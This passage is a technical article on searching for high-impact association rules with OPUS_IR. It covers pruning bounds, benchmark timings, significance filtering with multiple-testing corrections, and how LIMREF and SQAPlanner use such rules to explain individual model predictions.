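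The list SoFar also makes skipping more effective. If the check in step 2 shows that no antecedent containing c can give a wanted rule, the program skips the three longer combinations of c with a and b. It also never adds c to SoFar, so it won't combine c with d later, which removes another four. Webb contrasts this with a fixed-order search, where pruning the branch for c removes only one combination and leaves c in the other branches. In OPUS, each successful check removes about half of the remaining combinations.

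A k-optimal search keeps a list of the best k rules found so far. Once the list is full, a new rule must score higher than the lowest-scoring rule on the list, which it then replaces. This minimum score never falls, so the program can skip more branches as the search continues.

Some constraints let the program skip a branch immediately. If an antecedent covers fewer records than the minimum, so does every longer antecedent that contains it. But a rule that fails a minimum mean can still lead to longer rules that meet it. With a minimum of 7, the rule for "num at 10 or below" fails because its mean is 6.63. Adding cat1 = A raises the mean to 9.1. In this case, another version of Huang's pseudocode leaves the shorter rule out of the results but still examines the longer ones. If the highest output in a group is below 7, as it is for cat1 = B, the program can skip the whole branch, because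 no subset of that group can have a mean of 7 or more.

Webb states that the OPUS search always finds the wanted rules as long as its tests for skipping branches are correct. Each test needs an optimistic estimate, a number at least as high as the best score anywhere in the branch. If the estimate is too low even once, the search may miss the best rule without any warning, whereas an estimate that is much too high only slows the search.

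### A limit on the impact of longer rules

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to make this estimate, because the method depends on the measure. For impact, adding up how far each covered record's output is above the overall mean, ignoring records below it, always gives a valid upper limit.

The five records with cat1 = B have outputs of 3, 2, 6.3, 4.8 and 0, and the overall mean is 5.19. Only 6.3 is above the mean, by 1.11, so adding conditions to cat1 = B can't raise the impact above 1.11. If k is 1 and the program has already found cat1 = A with an impact of 9.85, it can skip every combination that contains cat1 = B.

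To prove that the limit holds in general, write d for a record's output minus the overall mean. The impact of a rule is the sum of d over the records it covers. Let S be the set of records that an antecedent covers, and let T be the set that remains after adding more conditions. Every record in T is also in S. Then

impact of the longer rule = sum of d over T
≤ sum of the positive values of d over T
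≤ sum of the positive values of d over S.

The second line leaves out the negative values and the third may add more positive values from S, and neither change can reduce the sum. This is true for any number of extra conditions, so a single calculation covers the whole branch. The program can do this calculation while it adds up the outputs for the rule itself.

The search for the single best rule in the ten-record table then goes as follows:

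| Antecedent examined | Limit | Impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat1 = A | 9.85 | 9.85 | becomes the best rule |
| cat1 = B | 1.11 | | skipped |
| num at 10 or below | 8.93 | | skipped |
| num above 10 | 2.03 | | skipped |
| cat2 = C | 10.96 | 7.77 | not the best, but longer rules could be |
| cat2 = C and cat1 = A | 9.85 | | skipped |
| cat2 = D | 0 | | skipped |

The program examines only seven of the 63 non-empty combinations, yet its result is guaranteed to be correct. It can skip "cat2 = C and cat1 = A" because that combination can at best tie with the best one found so far. The combination in fact covers the same five records as "cat1 = A".

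The order of the conditions affects the amount of work but not the highest impact. If the program goes through the six conditions in reverse, it reaches cat1 = A last and examines twelve combinations instead of seven. A larger k also means more work, because the program then compares each limit with the impact of the rule in k-th place, which is lower. The fifth-highest impact in this table is 7.77, so with k = 5 the program could no longer skip "num at 10 or below", whose limit is 8.93.

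The limit is often higher than any real rule can reach. For "num at 10 or below", the best longer rule has an impact of only 7.82, because no combination of the available conditions covers exactly records 4, 7 and 10. Requiring rules to cover a minimum number of records can lower the limit. The three highest outputs among records with cat1 = B are 6.3, 4.8 and 3, which add up to 1.47 less than three times the average output. So if every rule must cover at least three records, no rule with cat1 = B can have a positive impact.

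Ranking by the mean requires a different limit. If a rule must cover at least c records, the mean of a longer rule can't exceed the mean of the c highest outputs in the group. With cat1 = B and a minimum of two records, this limit is 5.55, the mean of 6.3 and 4.8. Without a minimum, the limit is the highest single output, so every group with one very high output has to stay in the search.

The limit for impact, calculated over the whole table, also gives a maximum against which to compare each rule. The positive differences sum to 10.96, so no rule can have a higher impact than that. The rule cat1 = A reaches 90% of this maximum. If the best rule in a search reached only 5%, the listed conditions would poorly describe where the model's outputs are high, and the analyst might need better summary features or different cuts.

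### Running times

Huang and Webb tested OPUS_IR on ten public databases, using a computer with a 933 MHz processor and 1.5 GB of memory. They searched for the 1,000 highest-impact rules, allowing at most five conditions in an antecedent, or four for the forest-cover data (covtype). They repeated the search with two filters that discard rules which add nothing to simpler ones. For comparison, they ran an implementation of Apriori with the same minimum coverage and maximum length. The times are in seconds.

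| Database | Records | Conditions | OPUS_IR, no filters | OPUS_IR, both filters | Apriori |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abalone | 4,117 | 24 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| heart | 270 | 40 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| housing | 506 | 49 | 0.06 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 77 | 0.47 | 29.14 | 4.16 |
| ipums.la.97 | 70,187 | 1,693 | 7.25 | 623.52 | out of memory |
| ipums.la.98 | 74,954 | 1,610 | 1,382.66 | 1,860.31 | out of memory |
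| ipums.la.99 | 88,443 | 1,889 | 874.20 | 1,414.88 | out of memory |
| ticdata2000 | 5,822 | 771 | 1,996.57 | 10,808.03 | out of memory |
| census income | 199,523 | 522 | 873.74 | 3,781.60 | 7,448.52 |
| covtype | 581,012 | 131 | 8,927.16 | 9,451.20 | 1,496.76 |

The clearest difference between Apriori and OPUS_IR is in memory use. Apriori failed on all four databases with more than 700 conditions, in one case after running for more than five hours, while OPUS_IR finished on all four. Apriori finished on the census-income data, but it had to handle almost 315 million frequent itemsets and took longer than OPUS_IR did with both filters.

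The times for the other databases are less favourable to OPUS_IR than the paper's discussion suggests. Huang and Webb write that Apriori took much longer than OPUS_IR on German credit, but this is true only when OPUS_IR runs without the significance filter. Apriori took 4.16 seconds there, and OPUS_IR with both filters took about 29. Apriori was faster than the filtered search on five of the six databases where it finished.

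But Huang and Webb couldn't find an implementation of Aumann and Lindell's method, so they measured only its first stage, in which Apriori finds the antecedents without calculating means or impacts or testing significance. On German credit, a complete two-stage method would still have had to collect target statistics for more than 2.7 million itemsets. The experiment doesn't measure how long that would take, so it doesn't show which method is faster on small databases.

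These figures are also from 2005, so a current computer with far more memory might complete some of the searches that failed, although the number of itemsets can grow much faster than memory. According to Webb, a direct search like OPUS does better if going through the data is fast and if it can skip most antecedents, and Apriori does better if there are few frequent itemsets. More memory makes it easier to hold the data but doesn't reduce the number of antecedents.

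The size of a table doesn't reliably predict how long OPUS_IR will take. Two of the census databases, ipums.la.97 and ipums.la.98, have similar numbers of records and conditions, but the unfiltered search took 7 seconds on one and 23 minutes on the other. How much of the search the program can skip depends on how the target relates to the conditions. Huang and Webb's targets were measured values such as incomes, so their times may not apply to a model's outputs. An analyst can start with a short maximum rule length and a small k, then increase them if the search finishes quickly.

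### Subgroup discovery

Finding impact rules is almost the same task as subgroup discovery with a numeric target, so current methods can also be found under that name. Subgroup discovery scores each subgroup with a quality measure. If that measure is coverage times the difference in means, the best subgroups are exactly the impact rules with the highest impact.

The separate names are partly a historical accident. Webb's web page *OPUS Search* includes the abstract of *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, a 2009 survey by Novak, Lavrac and Webb. The survey treats subgroup discovery and two related fields as variants of one task that use different terminology and claim different goals. It deals with labelled data, but it finds that the scores in these fields all trade coverage against precision, and the choice between impact and the mean involves a very similar trade-off.

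The main practical difference is in the search. Many subgroup discovery programs use beam search, which scores all the single conditions, keeps a fixed number of the best, and extends only those. This is fast, but it can miss a rule whose conditions score poorly on their own. Suppose a model forecasts 20 kWh for offices on weekdays and homes at weekends, and 10 kWh for offices at weekends and homes on weekdays, with ten records of each type. The means for offices, homes, weekdays and weekends are all 15 kWh, the same as the overall mean. All four conditions therefore have an impact of zero, and the search may drop them all in favour of conditions with slightly positive impacts. It would then never test the rule "office and weekday", which has an impact of 50.

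An exhaustive search with the limit on impact would find it. The ten office records from weekdays are each 5 kWh above the mean, so the limit for "office" is 50. The program therefore continues unless it already has k rules that are at least as good. This matters for explaining models because people often choose complex models for their ability to combine features in this way.

Exhaustive methods are still in development. *Better Short than Greedy* (2021), by Boley, Teshuva and colleagues, whose abstract is also on *OPUS Search*, applies the same general type of search, called branch and bound, to boosting, which builds a predictive model by adding one rule at a time. Earlier methods built each rule greedily, taking the condition that looked best at each step. The new algorithm finds the best possible rule each time, using a bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of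 records covered. According to the abstract, the resulting models consistently predicted better than those built from greedy rules on a wide range of common benchmarks. This result is about prediction, not explanation, but it shows that exact search is feasible on ordinary tables and can be worth the extra effort.

### Software

Webb's page *Association discovery* links to an implementation of impact rules in the GitHub repository Significant_impact_rule. The page also lists two better-known programs that are easy to confuse with it. Magnum Opus, which contains many of Webb's techniques for association discovery, is now part of the commercial platform BigML. OPUSMiner has an R package, but it finds itemsets, which have no numeric target.

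The open-source Python package pysubgroup supports subgroup discovery with numeric targets. Its standard score for these targets multiplies the difference in means by the group's size raised to a power the user sets, so a power of 1 ranks subgroups by impact. The package offers both beam search and exhaustive search, so the analyst should check which one she has selected.

Small problems don't need special software. With 100 conditions and at most three in an antecedent, there are 166,750 combinations, and a short program can calculate the impact of every one. With 1,889 conditions, the same limit gives more than a billion combinations, so it becomes worthwhile to skip some of them. Calculating every impact in a small problem is also a good way to test a faster program, since both methods should return the same k highest impacts.

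## Removing rules that are due to chance or add nothing

A list of the k rules with the highest impact can still be a poor explanation. Many of the rules may describe the same records using different conditions, and others may have a high mean only because of which inputs happened to be in the data. Huang and Webb therefore added filters to OPUS_IR that discard such rules during the search, so other rules can take their places among the k.

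With a minimum coverage of 0.3, or three records, the search finds 15 rules in the ten-record table. Six are trivial, and only two of the other nine are significant.

| Antecedent | Records covered | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat1 = A | 1, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 7.16 | significant |
| cat2 = C | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 6.30 | significant |
| num at 10 or below | 3, 4, 7, 10 | 6.63 | not significant |
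| num above 10 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4.23 | not significant |
| cat1 = B | 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 3.22 | not significant |
| cat2 = D | 2, 8, 9 | 2.60 | not significant |
| cat1 = A and num above 10 | 1, 5, 6 | 5.87 | not significant |
| cat2 = C and num above 10 | 1, 5, 6 | 5.87 | not significant |
| cat1 = B and num above 10 | 2, 8, 9 | 2.60 | not significant |
| cat1 = A and cat2 = C | 1, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 7.16 | trivial (same as cat1 = A) |
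| cat2 = C and num at 10 or below | 3, 4, 7, 10 | 6.63 | trivial (same as num at 10 or below) |
| cat1 = B and cat2 = D | 2, 8, 9 | 2.60 | trivial (same as cat2 = D) |
| cat2 = D and num above 10 | 2, 8, 9 | 2.60 | trivial (same as cat2 = D) |
| cat1 = A, cat2 = C and num above 10 | 1, 5, 6 | 5.87 | trivial (same as cat1 = A and num above 10) |
| cat1 = B, cat2 = D and num above 10 | 2, 8, 9 | 2.60 | trivial (same as cat1 = B and num above 10) |

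### Trivial rules

A rule is trivial if it covers exactly the same records as one of its parents. Every record with cat1 = A also has cat2 = C, so adding cat2 = C to the antecedent cat1 = A changes none of the rule's statistics. *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) gives the example of a rule that links pregnancy to oedema, a type of swelling. Adding "female" to the antecedent gives an equally strong rule, but the reader learns nothing new.

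All extensions of a trivial rule are also trivial. If "a and b" covers the same records as a alone, then every record that satisfies a also satisfies b. With another condition c, every record that satisfies "a and c" must also satisfy b, so "a, b and c" covers the same records as its parent "a and c" and is trivial. The same is true for any number of extra conditions, so once the program finds a trivial rule, it can skip all of that rule's extensions.

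The program only has to compare each rule with its direct parents, because removing a condition never reduces the set of covered records. If a rule covers the same records as a parent with several fewer conditions, so does every rule in between, including a direct parent.

This filter misses some duplicates. The rules "cat1 = A and num above 10" and "cat2 = C and num above 10" both cover records 1, 5 and 6, but neither is a parent of the other, so neither is trivial. The analyst can find such pairs by comparing the lists of covered records.

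Whether a rule is trivial also depends on the inputs she submits. If she adds an input with cat1 = A and cat2 = D, the rule "cat1 = A and cat2 = C" no longer covers the same records as the rule "cat1 = A". The two means may then differ, which would be worth knowing if the model uses both features.

### Significant rules

Adding an irrelevant condition to a rule usually changes the mean slightly, about as likely up as down. In Webb's example, adding "data miner" to the rule about pregnancy and oedema has no real effect, but the longer rule may look slightly stronger by chance. If a longer rule only had to have a higher mean than its parents, many useless rules would therefore be kept.

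Huang and Webb require the difference to pass a t-test. A rule is significant if its mean is significantly higher than that of every direct parent. The records under the rule are also part of the parent's group, whereas a t-test needs two separate samples. The program therefore compares them with the parent's remaining records, as Huang explains in her thesis. A standard form of the test calculates

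t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records, and s is the standard deviation within the two groups combined. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this high if the true means are equal. The rule passes if p is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

For a rule with one condition, the only direct parent is the empty antecedent, which covers every record. The rule for cat1 = A must therefore have a significantly higher mean than the five records with cat1 = B. It does, with means of 7.16 and 3.22 (t = 2.84, p = 0.01). The rule for cat2 = C is also significant (p = 0.03), but the rule for "num at 10 or below" is not (p = 0.11).

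A rule with two conditions has to pass two tests, one against each parent. The rule "cat2 = C and num above 10" has a mean of 5.87, compared with 2.60 for the other records with num above 10, so it passes the first test (p = 0.04). But the other records with cat2 = C have a mean of 6.63, so it fails the second. Trivial rules always fail because at least one parent has no other records to compare them with.

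A significant rule doesn't have to beat parents that lack two or more of its conditions. Huang defends this with an example in which customers in district A bring in a mean profit of 1,000. The mean is only 500 for those over 50, but 1,000 for engineers over 50. She would keep the rule about engineers because it identifies which older customers are profitable, even though its mean is no higher than the whole district's. Webb has a more practical reason for comparing rules only with direct parents. A rule with ten conditions has 1,023 parents, but only ten of them are direct.

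### Derivative partial rules

A rule can pass these tests even though only part of its group has unusually high values. Huang illustrates this with a retailer's customers:

| Antecedent | Customers | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|
| age above 50 | 200 | 100 |
| district A | 200 | 100 |
| age above 50 and district A | 100 | 200 |

The 200 customers over 50 bring in 20,000 in total, all of it from the 100 who live in district A. The other customers over 50 and the younger customers in district A bring in nothing on average. A retailer who used only the age rule or only the district rule would spend half the effort on unprofitable customers.

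Huang calls the two shorter rules derivative partial rules. She defines a significant rule as derivative partial if, for some further condition x, the records that satisfy the antecedent but not x do not have a significantly higher mean than the records that fail the antecedent. The evidence for such a rule therefore depends on the records that also satisfy x.

In the ten-record table, the rule for cat2 = C is derivative partial. Without the records with cat1 = A, the rule covers only records 3 and 7. Their mean is 4.15, compared with 2.60 for the records with cat2 = D, and p is 0.28. The evidence for the rule therefore comes mainly from the five records with cat1 = A.

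The weakness of this definition is that a small group can fail a test because it has too few records. In the rule for cat1 = A, if the two records with num at 10 or below are set aside, the other three still have a mean of 5.87, well above the 3.22 for cat1 = B. But p is 0.06, so the definition, read strictly, would discard this rule as well.

Huang's program is less likely to remove a rule, because it checks the rule only against longer rules that are themselves significant and cover enough records. None of the longer rules in the ten-record table meets both requirements, so the program would keep cat1 = A and cat2 = C. When explaining a model, showing a derivative partial rule next to the more specific one may be better than deleting it, because the reader can then see that the model's high outputs depend on a combination of conditions.

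### How many rules the filters removed

Huang and Webb tested the first two filters on the ten databases from their timing experiment. They searched each for the 1,000 rules with the highest impact, then counted how many were non-trivial and how many were significant at the 0.05 level. They ran a separate search for the top 1,000 significant rules, which returned fewer if the database didn't contain that many.

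| Database | Non-trivial rules in the top 1,000 | Significant rules in the top 1,000 | Rules from the search for significant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| abalone | 998 | 173 | 173 |
| heart | 923 | 52 | 100 |
| housing | 935 | 83 | 288 |
| German credit | 738 | 31 | 295 |
| ipums.la.97 | 31 | 31 | 1,000 |
| ipums.la.98 | 138 | 133 | 1,000 |
| ipums.la.99 | 578 | 297 | 1,000 |
| ticdata2000 | 564 | 1 | 1,000 |
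| census income | 466 | 30 | 1,000 |
| covtype | 386 | 316 | 1,000 |

Only 1,147 of the 10,000 highest-impact rules were significant. The filter should run during the search, as the result for ticdata2000 shows. Filtering the finished list would have left one rule, even though the database contained at least 1,000 that could pass the test. Their impacts were too low for the original list, which was filled with variations on stronger rules.

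The triviality filter removed fewer rules on most databases, but it can save a lot of time. For example, 969 of the top 1,000 rules on ipums.la.97 were trivial, and the filter cut the search for significant rules from 7,365 seconds to 624. On the small databases, the filter made almost no difference.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the discarded rules were false, because nobody knows which rules are true in these databases. It also doesn't show that the remaining rules are reliable.

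### Multiple testing

A rule with no real advantage has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a significance test at the 0.05 level. That may be acceptable for a single rule chosen in advance, but a search program tries a huge number of rules. The 1,693 conditions in ipums.la.97 form up to 1.43 million pairs. If each pair had a one-in-twenty chance of passing, about 72,000 would pass by luck.

The actual number would probably be lower, since some pairs are impossible and each of the others has to beat two parents. But the second comparison does little to prevent false rules if one condition has a real effect. Suppose large homes do get higher forecasts, and the analyst adds an irrelevant condition, such as an even meter number. The pair easily beats "even meter number" because it covers only large homes, so only the comparison with "large home" can rule it out. Every irrelevant condition she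 could add to "large home" gives another chance of a false rule.

Webb demonstrated the problem by generating 100 random datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes-or-no columns that had no relation to one another. He searched each dataset for the 1,000 best association rules that passed a significance test at the 0.05 level. Every search returned 1,000 rules, and all of them were false. His rules had yes-or-no targets and he used Fisher's exact test, but the same problem affects t-tests on impact rules.

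Huang and Webb acknowledge this and call automatic filtering with such tests "inherently statistically unsound". Such filtering can accept false rules and reject true ones. They leave the problem aside and refer to Webb's *Statistically Sound Exploratory Rule Discovery* (2004), where the solution is to test the rules on data that the search did not use.

### Corrections and holdout tests

Webb's 2006 paper compares two solutions. The first is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of possible tests. For 1.43 million pairs, the level drops from 0.05 to about 0.000000035. The probability of accepting even one false rule is then at most 5%, regardless of how the tests are related.

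The divisor has to be the number of rules the program could have returned, not just the k rules on the final list. In one of his random datasets, Webb found 12 rules that met a high minimum frequency. Dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a significance level of about 0.004, and two of the 12 rules passed at that level although both were false. The program had already selected the 12 rules for being unusually frequent, which was partly luck, and correcting for only 12 tests doesn't account for that selection.

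The second solution is a holdout test. The analyst divides the records into two parts, searches for rules in the first and tests them on the second. She then needs to correct only for the rules she tests, not for all the rules the program searched through. If she tests 1,000 rules, the Bonferroni level is 0.00005.

A holdout test also allows the Holm procedure, which is less strict but gives the same guarantee. The analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. With 1,000 candidates, the lowest must be at most 0.05/1,000, the next at most 0.05/999, and so on, until one fails. The analyst discards that rule and all the rules after it. The procedure needs all the p-values at the start, so it isn't practical during a search that skips most of the rules.

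Neither the Bonferroni correction nor the holdout method accepted a false rule in any of the random datasets. Webb also generated data with 40 true rules of varying strength. The Bonferroni correction found all 40, but the holdout method missed the eight weakest because rules that looked stronger filled all 1,000 places in its first stage.

On real data, the cost of the corrections varied. These are some of Webb's results for association rules with up to five conditions:

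| Dataset | Passed at 0.05 | Passed with Bonferroni correction | Passed holdout test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICDATA 2000 | 280 | 22 | 46 |
| IPUMS LA 99 | 383 | 282 | 297 |
| Retail | 3,315 | 51 | 101 |

About three-quarters of the rules from the IPUMS census data passed whichever method was used, but very few of the retail rules did. Some of the rejected rules may be true, since both methods raise the risk of missing real effects. The holdout test tended to find more rules when the search was very large, and the Bonferroni correction did relatively better in smaller searches. A holdout test has less data both for finding rules and for testing them. Across all the experiments on real data, it missed 2,554 of the 16,238 rules that passed with the Bonferroni correction. Most of these never reached the testing stage, mainly because they weren't frequent enough in half the data.

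Two approaches can reduce the number of real rules that the correction rejects. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) assigns different significance levels to different parts of the search. For example, an analyst could reserve half of the 5% risk for rules with one condition. With 1,693 conditions, each of those rules would have to pass at 0.000015, which is far less strict than the level for a search that includes every pair. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) also mentions procedures that control the expected share of false rules on the list. This is a weaker guarantee than avoiding every false rule, but it may be enough for an explanation made up of many rules.

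Webb's web page *Statistically sound association discovery* uses "statistically sound" for methods that strictly control the risk of false discoveries. In *LIMREF*, Rajapaksha and Bergmeir (2022) call OPUS_IR "statistically sound" and say it effectively controls spurious correlations. But the basic algorithm guarantees only that it finds the highest-scoring rules in the data, and a high score can be due to chance. The LIMREF paper reports no significance level, correction or holdout test for its rules. Its description therefore conflicts with Huang and Webb's warning, which applies even to OPUS_IR with a significance filter.

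### What significance means for a model's outputs

When an analyst studies a database, a significance test helps her judge whether a difference would also appear in the wider population. A model without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so chance enters only through which inputs she submitted. A significant result is therefore evidence that the difference would reappear with other inputs from the same source.

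No significance test is needed when the data include everyone the question is about. If the company wants to know how the model treats its 5,000 current customers and the analyst has submitted all of them, the means are exact for that group. A difference of 0.1 kWh is then real, and the analyst only has to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

If she draws inputs from a larger population, she also chooses how many to draw, and this can make almost any difference significant. Suppose the mean forecasts for two types of home differ by 0.1 kWh and the standard deviation within each type is 5 kWh. If her samples show exactly this difference, the results are:

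| Inputs of each type | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 4.47 | 0.000004 |

The model and the difference are the same in every row. A Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this, since the analyst can always reach a stricter significance level by submitting more inputs. The correction guards against differences that are due to chance, but this difference is real and too small to matter.

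Synthetic inputs that are near-copies of one another cause a further problem, because the t-test treats every record as independent evidence. If the analyst lists each of the ten records twice, she learns nothing new about the model, but the p-value of the rule for "num at 10 or below" falls from 0.11 to 0.03 and the rule becomes significant.

An ordinary t-test could overstate the evidence for a rule in LIMREF's neighbourhoods. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir select 50 similar households and generate 100 artificial consumption histories from each one. The test would treat the resulting records, more than 5,000 in all, as independent. But histories from the same household resemble each other, so the evidence could be closer to that of 50 independent records. One remedy is to average each household's outputs before testing, separately for the histories that satisfy the rule and those that don't, so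 that each household counts at most once on each side of the comparison. Households with histories on both sides then need a paired test.

The copies can also undermine a holdout test. If some of a household's artificial histories are in the search data and others are in the test data, a rule that fits that household by accident will probably pass. All the histories from one household should therefore be in the same dataset.

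A model also makes holdout testing much easier. An analyst who has only a database must set aside some of her data for the test, but with a model she can search all her records for rules and then test the rules by submitting new inputs to the model. These inputs don't need true values, so she can test rules about a forecast on households whose future consumption nobody has measured yet. The new inputs must come from the same source as the old ones but must not be copies of them.

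Correcting for many rules then takes fairly little extra data. Suppose a rule's true advantage over the parent's remaining records is 2 kWh and the standard deviation is again 5 kWh. To have a 90% chance of confirming the rule at the 0.05 level, the analyst needs about 107 fresh inputs on each side of the comparison. If she tests 1,000 rules with a Bonferroni correction, she needs about 334 on each side, roughly three times as many, although the level is a thousand times stricter.

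Because a p-value depends heavily on the number of inputs, the analyst should report the effect size with every rule. The most useful figures are the coverage, the impact, and the difference between the rule's mean and the mean of each direct parent's remaining records. She should calculate the means from new inputs, because the search favours rules whose means happened to be high in the original data. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as 1 kWh a day.

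A confidence interval shows how precise the estimated difference is. For cat1 = A, the difference from the other records is 3.94, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 7.1. If the smallest difference that matters is 1, ten records are too few to establish that the rule is useful, even though its p-value is 0.01.

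## Explaining a single prediction

A customer who asks why her forecast is high needs rules about households like hers and needs to know which of those rules apply to her. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir designed LIMREF to provide both. It runs OPUS_IR on a neighbourhood, a set of real and artificial consumption histories that resemble hers, and then compares each rule with her household and her forecast.

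Rajapaksha and Bergmeir developed LIMREF for a 2021 competition on explainable energy prediction. The organisers supplied a year of half-hourly readings from 3,248 smart meters, along with daily temperatures, and asked for a forecast for each month of the following year. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir trained one regression model on all the households, which forecasters call a global model. It forecasts each day from the 20 days before it, then treats that forecast as a reading when it forecasts the next day. LIMREF treats the model as a black box, so it could explain a different one in the same way.

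### From one household to a list of rules

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Compare the household's consumption history with the others and keep the 50 most similar.
2. Make 100 artificial histories from each of the 50.
3. Submit all 5,050 histories to the forecasting model and record the forecasts.
4. Calculate summary features for each history, such as its mean daily consumption, and add up the daily forecasts by month.
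5. Run OPUS_IR with conditions on the summary features and the monthly forecast as the target.
6. Sort the rules by whether the household meets the antecedent and whether its forecast is close to the rule's mean.
7. Show the customer the highest-impact rule of each type.

The first step measures similarity by dynamic time warping, which lets one series stretch or shrink in time to match another. For example, one household uses 10, 10, 24 and 10 kWh on four days, and another uses 10, 24, 10 and 10 kWh. Comparing them day by day gives a difference of 14 kWh on two days. Dynamic time warping matches the two peaks and gives a distance of zero, because the households' usage differs only in the day of the peak.

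Rajapaksha and Bergmeir also normalize each series by its mean before comparing them, which largely removes differences in overall level. A small flat and a large house can therefore be neighbours if their consumption rises and falls similarly. This affects the rules LIMREF can find, because if all 50 neighbours used about the same amount of electricity, no condition on mean consumption could separate high forecasts from low ones.

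The artificial histories come from a bootstrap, a method that makes new data by resampling old data. It splits a history into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and an irregular remainder. It then cuts the remainder into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random, and adds them back to the trend and the pattern. The result resembles a year of the same household's consumption with different irregular ups and downs. Drawing each day's consumption separately would destroy the order of the days, which the forecasting model relies on.

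Repeating this for every household takes many queries. The paper gives a total of over 17 million series, based on 3,428 households, but elsewhere it lists 3,248 meters. That would make the total about 16 million, so someone probably swapped two digits.

For the fourth step, Rajapaksha and Bergmeir used the mean, highest and lowest daily consumption, the average temperature and the month. They then ranked the rules by impact because they regarded consumption as an intermediate quantity. For a target that was an end in itself, such as profit, they would have used the sum. As written, their formula would make every impact zero, because it uses the rule's own mean instead of the neighbourhood's.

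### Sorting rules that predict a label

The sorting in step 6 is older than LIMREF. *LoRMIkA* (Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Wray Buntine, 2019) introduced it in a method that explains classifiers with association rules from a neighbourhood. *SQAPlanner* (Rajapaksha, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2021) applied it to models that predict which files of a software project will contain defects. Both methods use rules with a class label on the right-hand side, which makes the scheme easier to follow than when the right-hand side is a number.

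In SQAPlanner's main example, a file has 200 lines of code and the model predicts that it is defective. Rules fall into four types, depending on whether the file meets the rule's antecedent and whether the rule's label matches the prediction. The last column shows how many of 50 surveyed software practitioners agreed that each type of guidance would be useful.

| Rule | Does the file meet the antecedent? | Does the label match? | Type | Useful |
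|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 150 lines → defective | yes | yes | supporting | 82% |
| fewer than 500 lines → clean | yes | no | contradicting | 64% |
| more than 300 lines → defective | no | yes | hypothetical supporting | 52% |
| fewer than 100 lines → clean | no | no | counterfactual | 80% |

The supporting rule gives a reason for the prediction, and the counterfactual rule suggests a way to change it. Practitioners in the survey rated these two highest. The hypothetical supporting rule is a warning to the developers not to let the file grow beyond 300 lines, which is less useful when the model already predicts a defect. The survey measured practitioners' opinions of the guidance, so it can't show whether following the guidance prevents defects. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir report no similar survey of electricity customers.

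The supporting and contradicting rules can both be accurate even though the file meets both antecedents, because association rules allow exceptions and the two rules cover different groups of files. For example, most files with fewer than 500 lines may be clean even if most files with more than 150 lines are not.

SQAPlanner builds its neighbourhood from at least a fixed number of the most similar files in each class, so it always contains both defective and clean files. LIMREF selects neighbours regardless of their forecasts, so if all 50 have forecasts similar to the customer's, there may be no counterfactual rule to find.

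SQAPlanner makes artificial files by combining the feature values of real ones. One formula is x + (y − x) × α, where x and y are the values of a feature in two files and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If the files have 100 and 200 lines and α is 0.3, the new file has 130 lines. Another formula, x + (y − z) × μ, uses three files and a random μ between 0.5 and 1, and can produce values outside the range of the originals. If x = 100, y = 50, z = 200 and μ = 0.8, the new file would have −20 lines. Selecting similar files first makes such results less likely but doesn't rule them out.

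### Sorting rules that predict a number

A forecast of 568.93 kWh will almost never equal a rule's mean exactly. In LIMREF, Rajapaksha and Bergmeir therefore treat the right-hand side of a rule as true if the household's forecast is within one standard deviation of that mean, where the standard deviation is that of the forecasts for the neighbours that meet the antecedent. If the forecast is further away, the guidance also depends on whether the mean is higher or lower than the forecast, which matters to a customer who pays for electricity. The four types of rule therefore give six kinds of guidance, numbered G1 to G6 in the paper.

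| | Rule's mean close to the forecast | Rule's mean higher | Rule's mean lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household meets the antecedent | G1: why the forecast is what it is | G2: current habits to reconsider | G3: current habits to keep |
| Household doesn't meet it | G4: conditions that would leave the forecast about the same | G5: changes to avoid | G6: changes to make |

G5 and G6 are the counterfactual rules. The numbering differs from SQAPlanner's, where G4 is the counterfactual rule.

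The ten-record table can stand in for a neighbourhood. Record 3 has cat1 = B, cat2 = C and an output of 2, and four simple rules cover all four types:

| Antecedent | Does record 3 meet it? | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from 2 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat1 = B | yes | 3.22 | 2.44 | 1.22 | supporting (G1) |
| cat2 = C | yes | 6.30 | 2.48 | 4.30 | contradicting (G2) |
| cat2 = D | no | 2.60 | 2.42 | 0.60 | hypothetically supporting (G4) |
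| cat1 = A | no | 7.16 | 1.92 | 5.16 | counterfactual (G5) |

The model may not use cat1 at all, so the means alone don't justify explaining the prediction by saying either that the output is low because cat1 is B or that it would be higher if cat1 were A.

With this tolerance, a rule with a wide spread counts as supporting more easily, even though it narrows down the forecast less. Suppose one rule has a mean of 500 kWh and a standard deviation of 100 kWh, and another has a mean of 540 kWh and a standard deviation of 20 kWh. For a forecast of 568.93 kWh, the first rule counts as supporting and the second as contradicting, although the second rule's mean is much closer to the forecast. In the paper's formulas, the tolerance is a constant, which would avoid this problem, but in its text the tolerance depends on the neighbours under each rule.

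One standard deviation is also a fairly tight limit. If the forecasts under a rule follow a bell curve, about 32% of them lie outside it, so even a rule that describes its group perfectly will count as contradicting for nearly a third of the members. Those customers will read that their present habits point to a higher or lower forecast, when they may just be at the edge of an ordinary group.

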